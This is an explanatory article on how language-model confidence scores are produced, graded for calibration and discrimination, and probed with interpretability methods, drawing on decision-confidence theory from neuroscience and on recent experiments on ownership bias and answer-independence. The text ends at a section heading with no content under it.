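# Explaining why a language model's answer is judged confident or factual

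## Confidence scores, calibration and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model's wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so researchers and developers attach confidence scores to them all. A confidence score is a number or phrase meant to indicate how likely an answer is to be correct. A system can use it to decide when to withhold an answer, consult a source or pass the question to a person. Statisticians worked out how to grade such scores decades ago, partly for weather forecasts. It is much less clear why a particular answer received a particular score, and research on that question draws on both the grading of scores and the inner workings of the model.

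### One answer, four scores

Verbal confidence is a percentage or phrase that a model generates as text when the prompt asks how confident it is. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) illustrates its scoring method with the question "Where was Charles Babbage born?" In the illustration, DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters and run it), answers "Cambridge" and states 80% confidence. Verbal confidence needs the least access of any score, since anyone who can send a prompt can ask for it, but it is harder to say what it measures.

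A different score comes from asking the same question several times. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the answers can differ, and in the illustration "Cambridge" comes up five times and "London" twice. The simplest agreement score is the share of the most frequent answer, here 5/7, or 71%. Podolak and Verma use semantic entropy, which first groups answers that mean the same thing ("Cambridge" and "Cambridge, UK" count as one) and then measures how spread out the groups are:

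$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. For five against two this gives 0.86 bits. Unanimous answers would give 0, and an even split between two answers would give 1. A variant described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group instead of counting them. Counting needs nothing beyond the model's text, but it costs several full responses per question, as *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The score measures how stable the model's answers are. A model can of course return the same wrong answer every time, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) makes the point that consistency alone does not guarantee correctness.

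Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, multiplying them gives a confidence score of 0.36. Longer answers tend to score lower because they multiply more factors, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.6. Both methods need the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. The score measures how likely the model is to produce this exact wording after this exact text, so changing either can change the score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fixed and varied only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after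 a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

The fourth score comes from a probe, a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. Training a probe requires access to these activations and a set of labelled examples, and the labels determine what the probe measures. In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a classifier on top of the model estimated the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree, which is different from predicting whether an answer is wrong. A probe can also run before the model has produced an answer.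 Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, distinguish answer-level uncertainty, which concerns one particular answer, from query-level uncertainty, which concerns whether the model can handle the question.

Babbage was born in London, so the answer in the illustration is wrong, despite its 80% confidence score and five votes out of seven. Factual accuracy depends on whether an answer matches the world, and a confidence score estimates how likely that is. One wrong answer does not show that the 80% score was bad, because answers with a good 80% score should be wrong about one time in five. The score can only be judged over many answers.

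### Grading a score

A confidence score is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the answers given confidence $p$ are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but the score can't be used to identify which 30% of its answers are wrong.

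The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by their confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_m$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

The best possible ECE is zero. The result depends on the number of bins, sometimes considerably. On one set of questions, Ghosh and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

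Discrimination is a separate virtue. It concerns whether correct answers score higher than wrong ones, and its measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of such bets that you win. With ties counted as half a win,

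$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

where $s^{+}$ is the score of a correct answer and $s^{-}$ that of a wrong one. Some papers leave out the second term, which makes no practical difference until a score has many ties. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The Brier score is sensitive to both virtues. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

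$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The measure is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 20 right, and gives a confidence of 20% every time. All the answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.20, so ECE is 0. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Every pair is a tie and counts as half, so AUROC is 800/1,600 = 0.5. The 20 correct answers each contribute (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to the Brier score and the 80 wrong ones each contribute (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, so the score is (12.8 + 3.2)/100 = 0.16. The confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones, and a person who knew the overall accuracy could produce it without reading the questions.

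Other scores for the same 100 answers show how the three measures come apart.

| Score given to the 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 60% for 20 answers (12 correct), 10% for the other 80 (8 correct) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| The same two groups at 0.6% and 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The last row has the opposite problem from the constant score. Its scores rank the answers as well as those in the row above, so AUROC is the same, but they are unreliable as probabilities. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an extreme example in which every confidence is below one per cent and AUROC is still a perfect 1.

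Meteorologists have a way of splitting the Brier score that makes the difference between the first two rows explicit:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, averaged over the answers. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty equals $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the overall accuracy. Here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The constant score has a reliability and resolution of 0. The score with two groups also has a reliability of 0, but its resolution is 0.04, which accounts for all of its advantage over the constant score.

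Some real models come fairly close to behaving like the constant forecaster. Ghosh and colleagues compared three kinds of score on 842 questions, using small models from the open-weight Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 7 billion parameters); 28% of the answers were correct. Verbal confidence had the best ECE at 0.037, followed by the probe at 0.050 and agreement among samples at 0.070. The Brier scores reversed the order, with 0.147 for agreement, 0.152 for the probe and 0.171 for verbal confidence. A constant score set at the overall accuracy would have got about 0.202, so verbal confidence improved on it only modestly. Verbal confidence did worse on the Brier score because its resolution was half that of agreement. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, verbal confidence (after the researchers had mapped it onto probabilities) never rose above 50%. It stayed near the base rate, which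 lowered its ECE. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC and the Brier score next to ECE.

Model developers generally don't publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration measure. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

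### From activations to tokens

All four scores start from the same computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few of their parts come up throughout the research on confidence.

The model first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers (28 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model). The layers do not replace the vector. Each reads it and adds something to it, and the running total at a position goes by the name of the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

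$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

$\text{Attn}_\ell$ stands for a set of attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head compares the vector at the current position with those at the current and earlier positions, gives each of them a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current stream. When the model is about to answer the question about Babbage, a head at the final position might put most of its weight on the surname and bring information about it to that position. Heads cannot draw on later positions, so a position in the middle of a text holds no information that depends on later words. Experimenters use this restriction to work out when the model computes something.

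The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much wider one, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original width. Studies often find that MLP blocks are involved when a model recalls a fact, although the difference in roles between attention heads and MLP blocks is only a tendency.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one logit, or raw score, per token. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

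$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "Cambridge" had a logit of 5, "London" had a logit of 4, and there were no other tokens, their probabilities would be 73% and 27%. The system then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole computation for the next token.

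Every component adds its output to the stream and the unembedding step is linear, so a logit is a sum of the components' contributions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to measure how much each head and each MLP block contributes directly to a given token's logit. In the example, a head that adds 1 to the logit of "London" makes the two cities' logits equal. The model rescales the vector before the unembedding step, so the sum holds only if we treat the scale as fixed for the given input. A component can also affect the logit indirectly, by changing the input to later components, and its direct contribution leaves this out.

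A standard transformer has no separate output for confidence, so it produces a stated confidence in the same way as any other text. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B how sure it was of an answer. The prompt ended in a colon, and the unembedding matrix turned the vector at that colon into logits for possible next words, such as the first word of "almost certain". Chen and colleagues obtain a score with less computation by asking the model whether it can answer a question accurately and comparing only the logits for "Yes" and "No", so the model need not generate anything.

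### Probing, patching, ablation and steering

Researchers who want to know where in this computation a score comes from have four main techniques.

Researchers use probing to test whether a property can be read from a model's activations. They run the model on many questions, record the vector at a chosen layer and position, and label each case, for example as correct or wrong. They then fit a simple classifier to part of the data and test it on the rest. Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything, and split each set of 500 questions 60/20/20 into training, calibration and test sets. If a probe does well, the information is present in a form a simple classifier can use, but the model itself may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists this as the technique's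 main weakness.

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation can change a model's output by copying that activation from one run into another. Kumaran and colleagues first corrupted the model's representation of its own answer by replacing the answer tokens' activations with averages over 100 other trials. They then restored the original activation at a single position and layer and measured how much of the original stated confidence returned. If much of it returns, that position carried enough information to produce the stated confidence. They also ran swaps, in which a high-confidence trial receives an activation from a low-confidence trial while its question and answer stay the same, which helps separate confidence from the content of the answer.

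Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the two usual forms, which set the component's activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the behaviour being studied collapses, the model depended on the original activation. A small effect is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

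Researchers use steering to test whether pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction changes its behaviour as expected. They commonly compute a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on low-confidence trials from the average on high-confidence trials, then add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs. If stated confidence rises when they add the vector and falls when they subtract it, the direction has some causal effect on stated confidence, but this doesn't show that the model uses that direction when it runs without intervention.

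Results from any of these interventions hold for the set-up that produced them and may not hold for others. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) collects earlier warnings that patching results can change with the prompts, the way the input is corrupted and the measure of success, and that they show a causal contribution but do not fully explain the model's algorithm. A more ambitious aim is to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one specific token. These methods are therefore fairly well suited to a one-word confidence report but poorly suited to a long chain of reasoning.

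### Prediction without explanation

Some confidence scores already help separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In Podolak and Verma's tests on 270 questions, semantic entropy did this for DeepSeek-R1-32B with an AUROC of 0.88. In tests by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.71, with an ECE of 0.12. Probes can find a signal even when stated confidence carries almost none. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters whose verbal confidence was close to chance, while probes on the same items scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

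None of these figures shows what produced the score. Semantic entropy can show that the answers split between Cambridge and London, but not why. Podolak and Verma found no scientific consensus on what verbal confidence represents, and Kumaran and colleagues started from the premise that nobody knew how models generate it. Judging whether they or anyone else have found out requires a standard for what an explanation must show, and a high AUROC cannot be that standard. A probe that reaches 0.8 might be detecting an assessment of the answer, the obscurity of the names in the question, or merely a topic on which the model often fails. Its output could be the same in each case.

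## What a confidence score could represent and what would count as explaining it

Someone who asks why DeepSeek-R1-32B was 80% confident that Charles Babbage was born in Cambridge could be asking several different questions, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

Someone who wants a confidence score explained may want to know which part of the input mattered. Kim and Kang address this kind of question by finding that the preceding text alone can change an answer's token score. Their finding identifies something outside the model that changes the score, but not how the model computes the score from it. Explaining the internal computation would mean identifying which positions, attention heads and MLP blocks turned the question and the answer into the token "80".

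We can ask what in its training led the model to respond this way. Babbage studied at Cambridge and later held a professorship there, so the two names probably appear together often in the training text. That could explain the high score, but it would be a poor reason for it, because where a person worked is weak evidence of where they were born. What caused a score is therefore a separate question from whether the score rests on reasons relevant to the answer's correctness.

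A well-calibrated confidence score may come from a sound weighing of the evidence or from a rule of thumb that happens to predict correctness, as Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. The same ambiguity arises in research on human perception. Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, distinguish three things a person's confidence might reflect: a calculated probability of being correct, the strength of the evidence behind the decision, or cues in the stimulus that usually go with uncertainty.

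### Tests for an explanation

Suppose a researcher proposes that a pattern of activation just after the answer represents the model's confidence, and that the stated percentage comes from this pattern. Four tests would show how good this explanation is.

The explanation should be causal, so changing the pattern should change the score, which is more than a probe can show.

An explanation should also be specific to confidence. Deleting the question from the prompt would probably change the score too, but only because it disrupts everything the model does. A more convincing intervention changes the confidence but not the answer. The pattern that the explanation identifies should also look similar across different answers that the model gives with equal confidence.

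Next, the explanation should predict scores on new cases. The most informative cases are those where rival explanations predict different scores. For example, if the pattern might only reflect how obscure a name is, the researcher should try easy questions about obscure people and hard questions about famous ones.

Finally, the explanation should help people catch more wrong answers, or anticipate more failures, than they would with the score alone. The right measure is how well people do these tasks, since a fluent but false explanation might please them as much as a true one.

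An explanation can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a list of ten thousand small contributions to a logit could be causal, specific and predictive without helping anyone. An explanation could also pass all four tests and show that the score is based on bad reasons, such as the mere co-occurrence of two names. Judging those reasons requires a standard for what confidence should be given the evidence, and statisticians and neuroscientists have one.

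### Confidence as a probability given the evidence

*Confidence and certainty* (2016), a neuroscience paper, proposes defining confidence as the probability that a decision is correct given the evidence. *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence* (Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs, 2016) works out what follows from this definition.

Take an observer who must choose between options A and B. The signal $s$ is +1 if A is right and −1 if B is right, and the two are equally likely. The observer has no direct access to the signal and receives only

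$$d = s + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sensible rule is to choose A when $d$ is positive and B when it is negative. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is right is

$$P(A \mid d) = \frac{e^{-(d-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(d-1)^2/2} + e^{-(d+1)^2/2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}}$$

The same holds for B with the sign reversed, so confidence in whichever option the observer chose is

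$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|d|}}$$

Evidence of $d = 0.5$ gives a confidence of 0.73 in A, and $d = 2$ gives 0.98. Evidence of $d = -2$ gives a confidence of 0.98 in B. If A was right, the observer has made a very confident error even though its calculation was correct. Such errors are rare because the noise must be −3 or lower, which happens about once in 740 trials.

The formula has the same form as the softmax function for two tokens. If a model's logit for A exceeded its logit for B by $2d$, its probability for A would equal the ideal confidence. Nobody can observe $d$ inside a language model, so we can only test indirectly whether the logits behave this way.

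### First-order and second-order confidence

In the example, the sign of $d$ determines the choice and the size of $d$ determines the confidence. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) calls this a first-order account. Confidence in such an account can never fall below 0.5, because the observer would have chosen the other option if the evidence had favoured it. A first-order observer can therefore be unsure of an answer but can't detect that it is probably wrong.

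People detect their own errors, often within moments of making them. Fleming and Daw account for this with a second-order model, in which the choice depends on one sample of evidence and the confidence on another. The two samples may share some of their noise. The observer evaluates its own choice much as it would evaluate someone else's, by estimating how likely the choice is to be right, given the second sample and the chooser's known reliability.

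Suppose the noise in the two samples is independent. With signals of ±1 and unit noise, the chooser is right 84% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.67. If the chooser picks A, a second sample $x$ adds $2x$ to the log-odds that A is right. When $x = 0$, confidence stays at 84%, based only on how often the chooser is right. When $x = -2$, the log-odds are 1.67 − 4 = −2.33 and confidence falls to 9%, so the observer has detected a probable error. The observer becomes less able to detect errors as the samples share more of their noise. When the samples are identical, the model reduces to the first-order one.

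Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate, postdecisional model, in which the observer keeps the original evidence and receives more after choosing. This model also allows error detection, but only the second-order model predicts that the act of choosing should inform confidence, as the chooser's record does in the example. If so, people should be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones when they rate their confidence after choosing than before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports this improvement in two experiments with human participants. The second-order model also predicts that average confidence should fall after a choice, but it fell in only one of the experiments.

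By the time a language model states its confidence, its answer is already part of the text, and the computation at later positions can draw on both the question and the answer. That computation might evaluate the answer afresh, or it might just pass on information from when the model chose the answer. Kumaran and colleagues cite recent experiments in which stated confidence and answer logits had separate effects on behaviour, which suggests that verbal confidence involves some second-order evaluation.

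A low score alone would not establish that the model evaluated its answer a second time. The lower limit of 0.5 assumes two options and an observer that always picks the one it favours. A model that samples its tokens at random will sometimes output the less probable option, whose token probability is below 0.5. On an open question with many possible answers, even the best candidate may warrant only 20% confidence. Better evidence would be a score that separates right from wrong answers among cases where the evidence behind the original choice was equally strong.

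### Why confidence should fall on errors

So far every signal has had a strength of 1. Now the strength varies from trial to trial, and the observer doesn't know it. On a trial with strength $\mu$, the evidence is normally distributed around $+\mu$ or $-\mu$. The following results show the evidence's average distance from zero, calculated separately for correct and wrong choices.

| Signal strength | Share of errors | Average size of d when correct | Average size of d when wrong |
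|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

A strong signal usually puts $d$ far on the correct side of zero. An error occurs only when noise pushes $d$ past zero, and it seldom goes much further, so on easy trials $d$ tends to be close to zero when the observer is wrong. Since the observer's confidence depends only on the size of $d$, average confidence rises with signal strength on correct trials and falls on errors. On a graph, the two lines start together and spread apart like half of an X, so the pattern is called the folded-X.

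Hangya and colleagues proved that the pattern doesn't depend on normally distributed noise. Their proof needs two main assumptions. The same evidence must produce the same confidence however difficult the trial is. As trials get easier, the evidence must also shift steadily towards high-confidence values on correct choices and low-confidence values on errors.

The table also shows how a calibrated observer can look overconfident. When the signal is zero, the observer is right half the time, but the average size of $d$ is 0.80, so average confidence exceeds 50%. Hangya and colleagues show that this average is exactly 75% if signals are spread evenly over a wide range and the noise is symmetric. The observer is still perfectly calibrated over all trials, and looks overconfident only because the experimenter has grouped the trials by the signal, which the observer could not see.

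The folded-X can't distinguish first-order from second-order confidence, because all three of Fleming and Daw's models produce it. It also doesn't identify a single formula for confidence. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (2025) compared human ratings with seven rules for computing confidence from neural networks, and all seven predicted lower confidence on errors when the task was easier.

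The pattern also disappears if the observer can tell how hard each trial is. An observer who knows the strength $\mu$ should compute confidence as $1/(1+e^{-2\mu|d|})$. At the average distances for wrong choices in the table, this gives 50%, 74% and 82%, so confidence rises on errors too. *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) gives the example of a driver looking at a traffic light through heavy rain, who can see the rain as well as the light. In its simulations, the line for errors goes from falling to flat to rising as information about difficulty becomes more reliable.

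### Testing the logits of multimodal models

Kumaran and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the study of Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence, brought this theory to models that accept images. Their candidate for $d$ was the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. They looked for four signatures:

- The model should choose an option more often as the evidence for it grows.
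- The logit difference should move steadily with the evidence, changing sign where the evidence does.
- Among equally difficult trials, a larger logit difference should mean a greater chance of being correct.
- The size of the logit difference should show the folded-X.

Simple images suited the purpose because they let the experimenters set the strength of the evidence exactly. In the contrast task, the model saw two patches of visual noise side by side and had to choose the one with higher contrast. The choice was impossible when the contrasts were equal and easy when they differed greatly.

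The theory requires noise, but these models give identical logits for identical images. Kumaran and colleagues therefore generated many images at each contrast difference, with new random patterns in the patches each time. The patterns did not affect the right answer but did change the model's logits. This variation between images replaced the variation in a person's perception when they see the same image twice.

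Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, showed all four signatures on this task. The contrast difference alone predicted whether the model was right with an AUROC of 0.864, the size of the logit difference with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. So the logits carried information about particular images beyond their overall difficulty. The logit difference rose with signal strength on correct trials (slope +8.08) and fell on errors (slope −1.11), which is the folded-X pattern.

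Qwen also showed the pattern when judging which of two circles was larger and whether a shape was angular or round. The researchers repeated the tests on Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B, and ran the contrast task on Gemini Flash 3, a commercial reasoning model. Once a reasoning model has written down its answer, its logits indicate near-certainty, so the researchers cut Gemini's reasoning at 90% of its length and read the logits there. The only clear exception to the pattern was Gemma 3 on the contrast task, where the line for errors was flat. They left out Gemma 4's results on circle size because it scored close to chance.

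These results rule out some simple accounts, such as a score that only tracks how easy an image looks, which would rise on errors as well as on correct answers. The results don't show whether the logits correspond to a probability of being correct or only to the raw strength of the evidence, since both put the trials in the same order. To distinguish the two possibilities, an experimenter would have to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength, as *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* also requires for studies of people. The experiments also did not look inside the models, so the components that produce the logit difference remain unknown.

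A further experiment tested whether the signal affects what the model does next. Qwen was shown its earlier answer to a contrast question and told to submit it, or to abstain if it had less than a 60% chance of being correct. It abstained on 87.7% of trials. The answers it submitted were right 99.95% of the time, against 92.2% for all answers, and the size of the logit difference predicted abstention better than the contrast difference did (AUROC 0.840 against 0.796). Kumaran and colleagues call the policy near-optimal, but the answers it withheld were 91.2% correct, far above the 60% in the instruction. The model ranked its answers well but set its cut-off too high. The experiment is also correlational, because nobody changed the logit difference to see whether abstention changed with it.

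### From blurred scenes to facts

The full pattern did not appear with more complicated images. Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen and Gemini questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured objects, such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects, and blurred the images to make the questions harder. The logit difference still helped predict correctness at a given level of blur, raising AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072. As the images got sharper, it rose on correct trials, but on errors it stayed roughly flat in three of the four comparisons and rose slightly in the fourth, Qwen's counting task.

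Kumaran and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the theory, because a contrast difference favours one answer over the other, while blur removes information without favouring either. Nobody knows how blur changes the evidence inside the model. The model might be using irrelevant information, ignoring relevant information or combining it badly, and the data don't show which. Rausch and Zehetleitner's work also suggests that a model might register that an image is hard to read, since blur is visible. In that case, ideal confidence could produce a flat or rising line on errors. The defence is reasonable, but if the absence of the pattern can't count against the theory in complex tasks, those tasks don't yet test it.

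Factual questions have the same difficulty, although Kumaran and colleagues tested one kind. They asked Qwen which city in each of 50,000 pairs had the larger population, and used the ratio of the populations as the signal strength. Qwen answered only 61.8% correctly. The folded-X still appeared, with slopes of +0.304 on correct trials and −0.145 on errors, and it was sharper in Gemma 3 12B, with slopes of +0.678 and −0.589.

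This extends the theory from perception to memory, but the size of the logit difference separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of just 0.59 in both models. The signal has the form the theory predicts when averaged over tens of thousands of questions, but it is little help in deciding whether to trust one answer.

The population ratio is also only a stand-in for the evidence that the model uses. Kumaran and colleagues illustrate the problem with a memory test in which a model must say which of two items appeared more often during the experiment but can't separate that from how familiar the items already were. Its evidence is then

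$$d = \Delta_{\text{experiment}} + \Delta_{\text{world}} + \epsilon$$

where the two $\Delta$ terms are the differences in familiarity from each source. Only the first bears on the right answer. The model could handle $d$ faultlessly and still be confident for a bad reason. In the same way, a model that mixed up a city's fame with its size could be very confident about a famous but fairly small city.

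The question "Where was Charles Babbage born?" is even less like the contrast task. It has no fixed pair of options, so there is no single logit difference to measure, and it has no natural scale of signal strength. Researchers can instead measure difficulty by the share of correct responses, as *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026) did for 60 questions posed with two options, four options or none. The confidence of GPT-4, now an old model, separated right from wrong answers less clearly than people's confidence did, and the separation varied with the format. Even the human participants departed from the folded-X pattern, since their confidence in wrong answers rose on the easiest quarter of the questions.

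The theory also assumes that errors come from noise around a signal that favors the correct answer. A language model's factual errors may instead come from the signal itself. If its training text links Babbage to Cambridge far more often than to London, the model may have strong evidence for the wrong city. An experimenter could reword the question many times, as Kumaran and colleagues varied their images, to see how much the evidence changes, but every version would still draw on the same training text.

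## What moves a stated confidence when the answer stays the same

Suppose a model answers that Babbage was born in Cambridge and gives 80% when a researcher asks how confident it is. The researcher can test possible reasons for that score by changing one feature of the conversation at a time and asking again. If the score is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, it should depend heavily on whether the answer is Cambridge or London, but not on who appears to have given the answer or whether the researcher asks for a percentage or a phrase.

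### Whose answer it is

Chat models receive a conversation in a chat template, a fixed format that marks each message as the user's or the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used this template to change who appeared to have written an answer. They took four-option questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in 57 subjects, and placed one option in either the assistant's message or the user's. Then they asked how confident the model was in that answer. They repeated this for all four options, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

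The experiment tested six open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and measured confidence in three ways: as a percentage, as a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and as P(True), the probability that the model gives to the token "true" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. On all three measures, every model gave more confidence to the answer in the assistant's message.

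| Form of confidence | Average gap (points) | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.0 (Qwen3 30B) | 31.2 (Gemma 3 4B) |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 35.4 (Qwen3 30B) |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 2.5 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 46.1 (Qwen3 30B) |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that, in tests on three benchmarks, models expressed up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. They call this an ownership bias.

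The researchers inserted the model's "own" answers, many of which it would not have picked. In ordinary use, the model chooses the answer in the assistant's message, and that is evidence that the answer is right. The six models picked the right option on 58% to 83% of these questions, while a random choice would be right 25% of the time. A model that had learned to trust the assistant's messages would therefore usually be justified, but not in this experiment. A model that had learned to stand by whatever it had said would produce the same gap. The results show that the position of the answer raises the score, but they fit both explanations.

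A simple way to counter this bias is to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. On average, this lowered ECE by 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. These reductions almost equal the falls in confidence (0.181 and 0.268), as expected if the change mainly lowered scores that were too high. Subtracting 18 points from every percentage would have lowered ECE by about as much and left the ranking of the answers almost unchanged.

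Ownership also explains only part of the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each model with its base version, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Instruction training raised ECE, measured on token probabilities, by about 13 points on average, and the chat template added fewer than 3.

### Which answer it is

The reverse experiment keeps the question and changes the answer. Seo, Lim and Kim (2026) argue in *ADVICE* that this often changes the model's verbal confidence surprisingly little. They call the model's failure to condition its confidence on its own answer "answer-independence", and consider it a primary cause of overconfidence.

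To measure it, they compared the distribution of possible confidence reports after a correct answer, $P$, with the distribution after an incorrect answer, $Q$. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which we can write with the same entropy $H$ that semantic entropy uses:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[H(P)+H(Q)\bigr]$$

The divergence is 0 when the model's distribution of reported confidence is the same after the right answer as after the wrong one. If a model had an 80% chance of reporting "90" and a 20% chance of reporting "50" after the right answer, and the reverse after the wrong one, the divergence would be 0.28 bits. Most questions had a divergence close to 0, but there was a long tail of questions on which the answer did affect the reported confidence. The tokens of the confidence report also put less attention on the answer than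 on the question.

Query-level confidence is meaningful even though it doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. *CALIBER* writes it as $P(c=1 \mid x)$ and confidence in a particular answer $\hat y$, reached by reasoning $z$, as $P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat y)$, where $c=1$ means that the answer is correct. The first is the average of the second over all the responses the model might give. In the Babbage illustration, two of seven samples said London, so the first kind of confidence should be about 29%. The second should be near 0% for Cambridge and near 100% for London. A model that reported 29% every time would still be calibrated over the seven samples, so answer-independence leads to overconfidence only if the model also overestimates how often it gets such questions right.

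Answer-independence seems to be severe in some models and mild in others. The ownership experiment can test for it because it put all four options of each question to the models. In the chat format, the percentages from Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.677 and a Brier score of 0.646, the same figures that a constant score of 92.7% for every option, right or wrong, would produce. Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.414 and a Brier score of 0.250. A constant score with that ECE would have a Brier score of 0.359, so Llama's confidence did depend on the option. Llama also had the smallest ownership gap for percentages and phrases, though with six models that could be a coincidence.

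A small difference in confidence between a right and a wrong answer can have other explanations. The model may lack the knowledge to distinguish the two, in which case similar confidence in both is appropriate. Or the confidence score may already be so close to the top of its scale that changes in the conversation could hardly move it.

### Scores that barely vary

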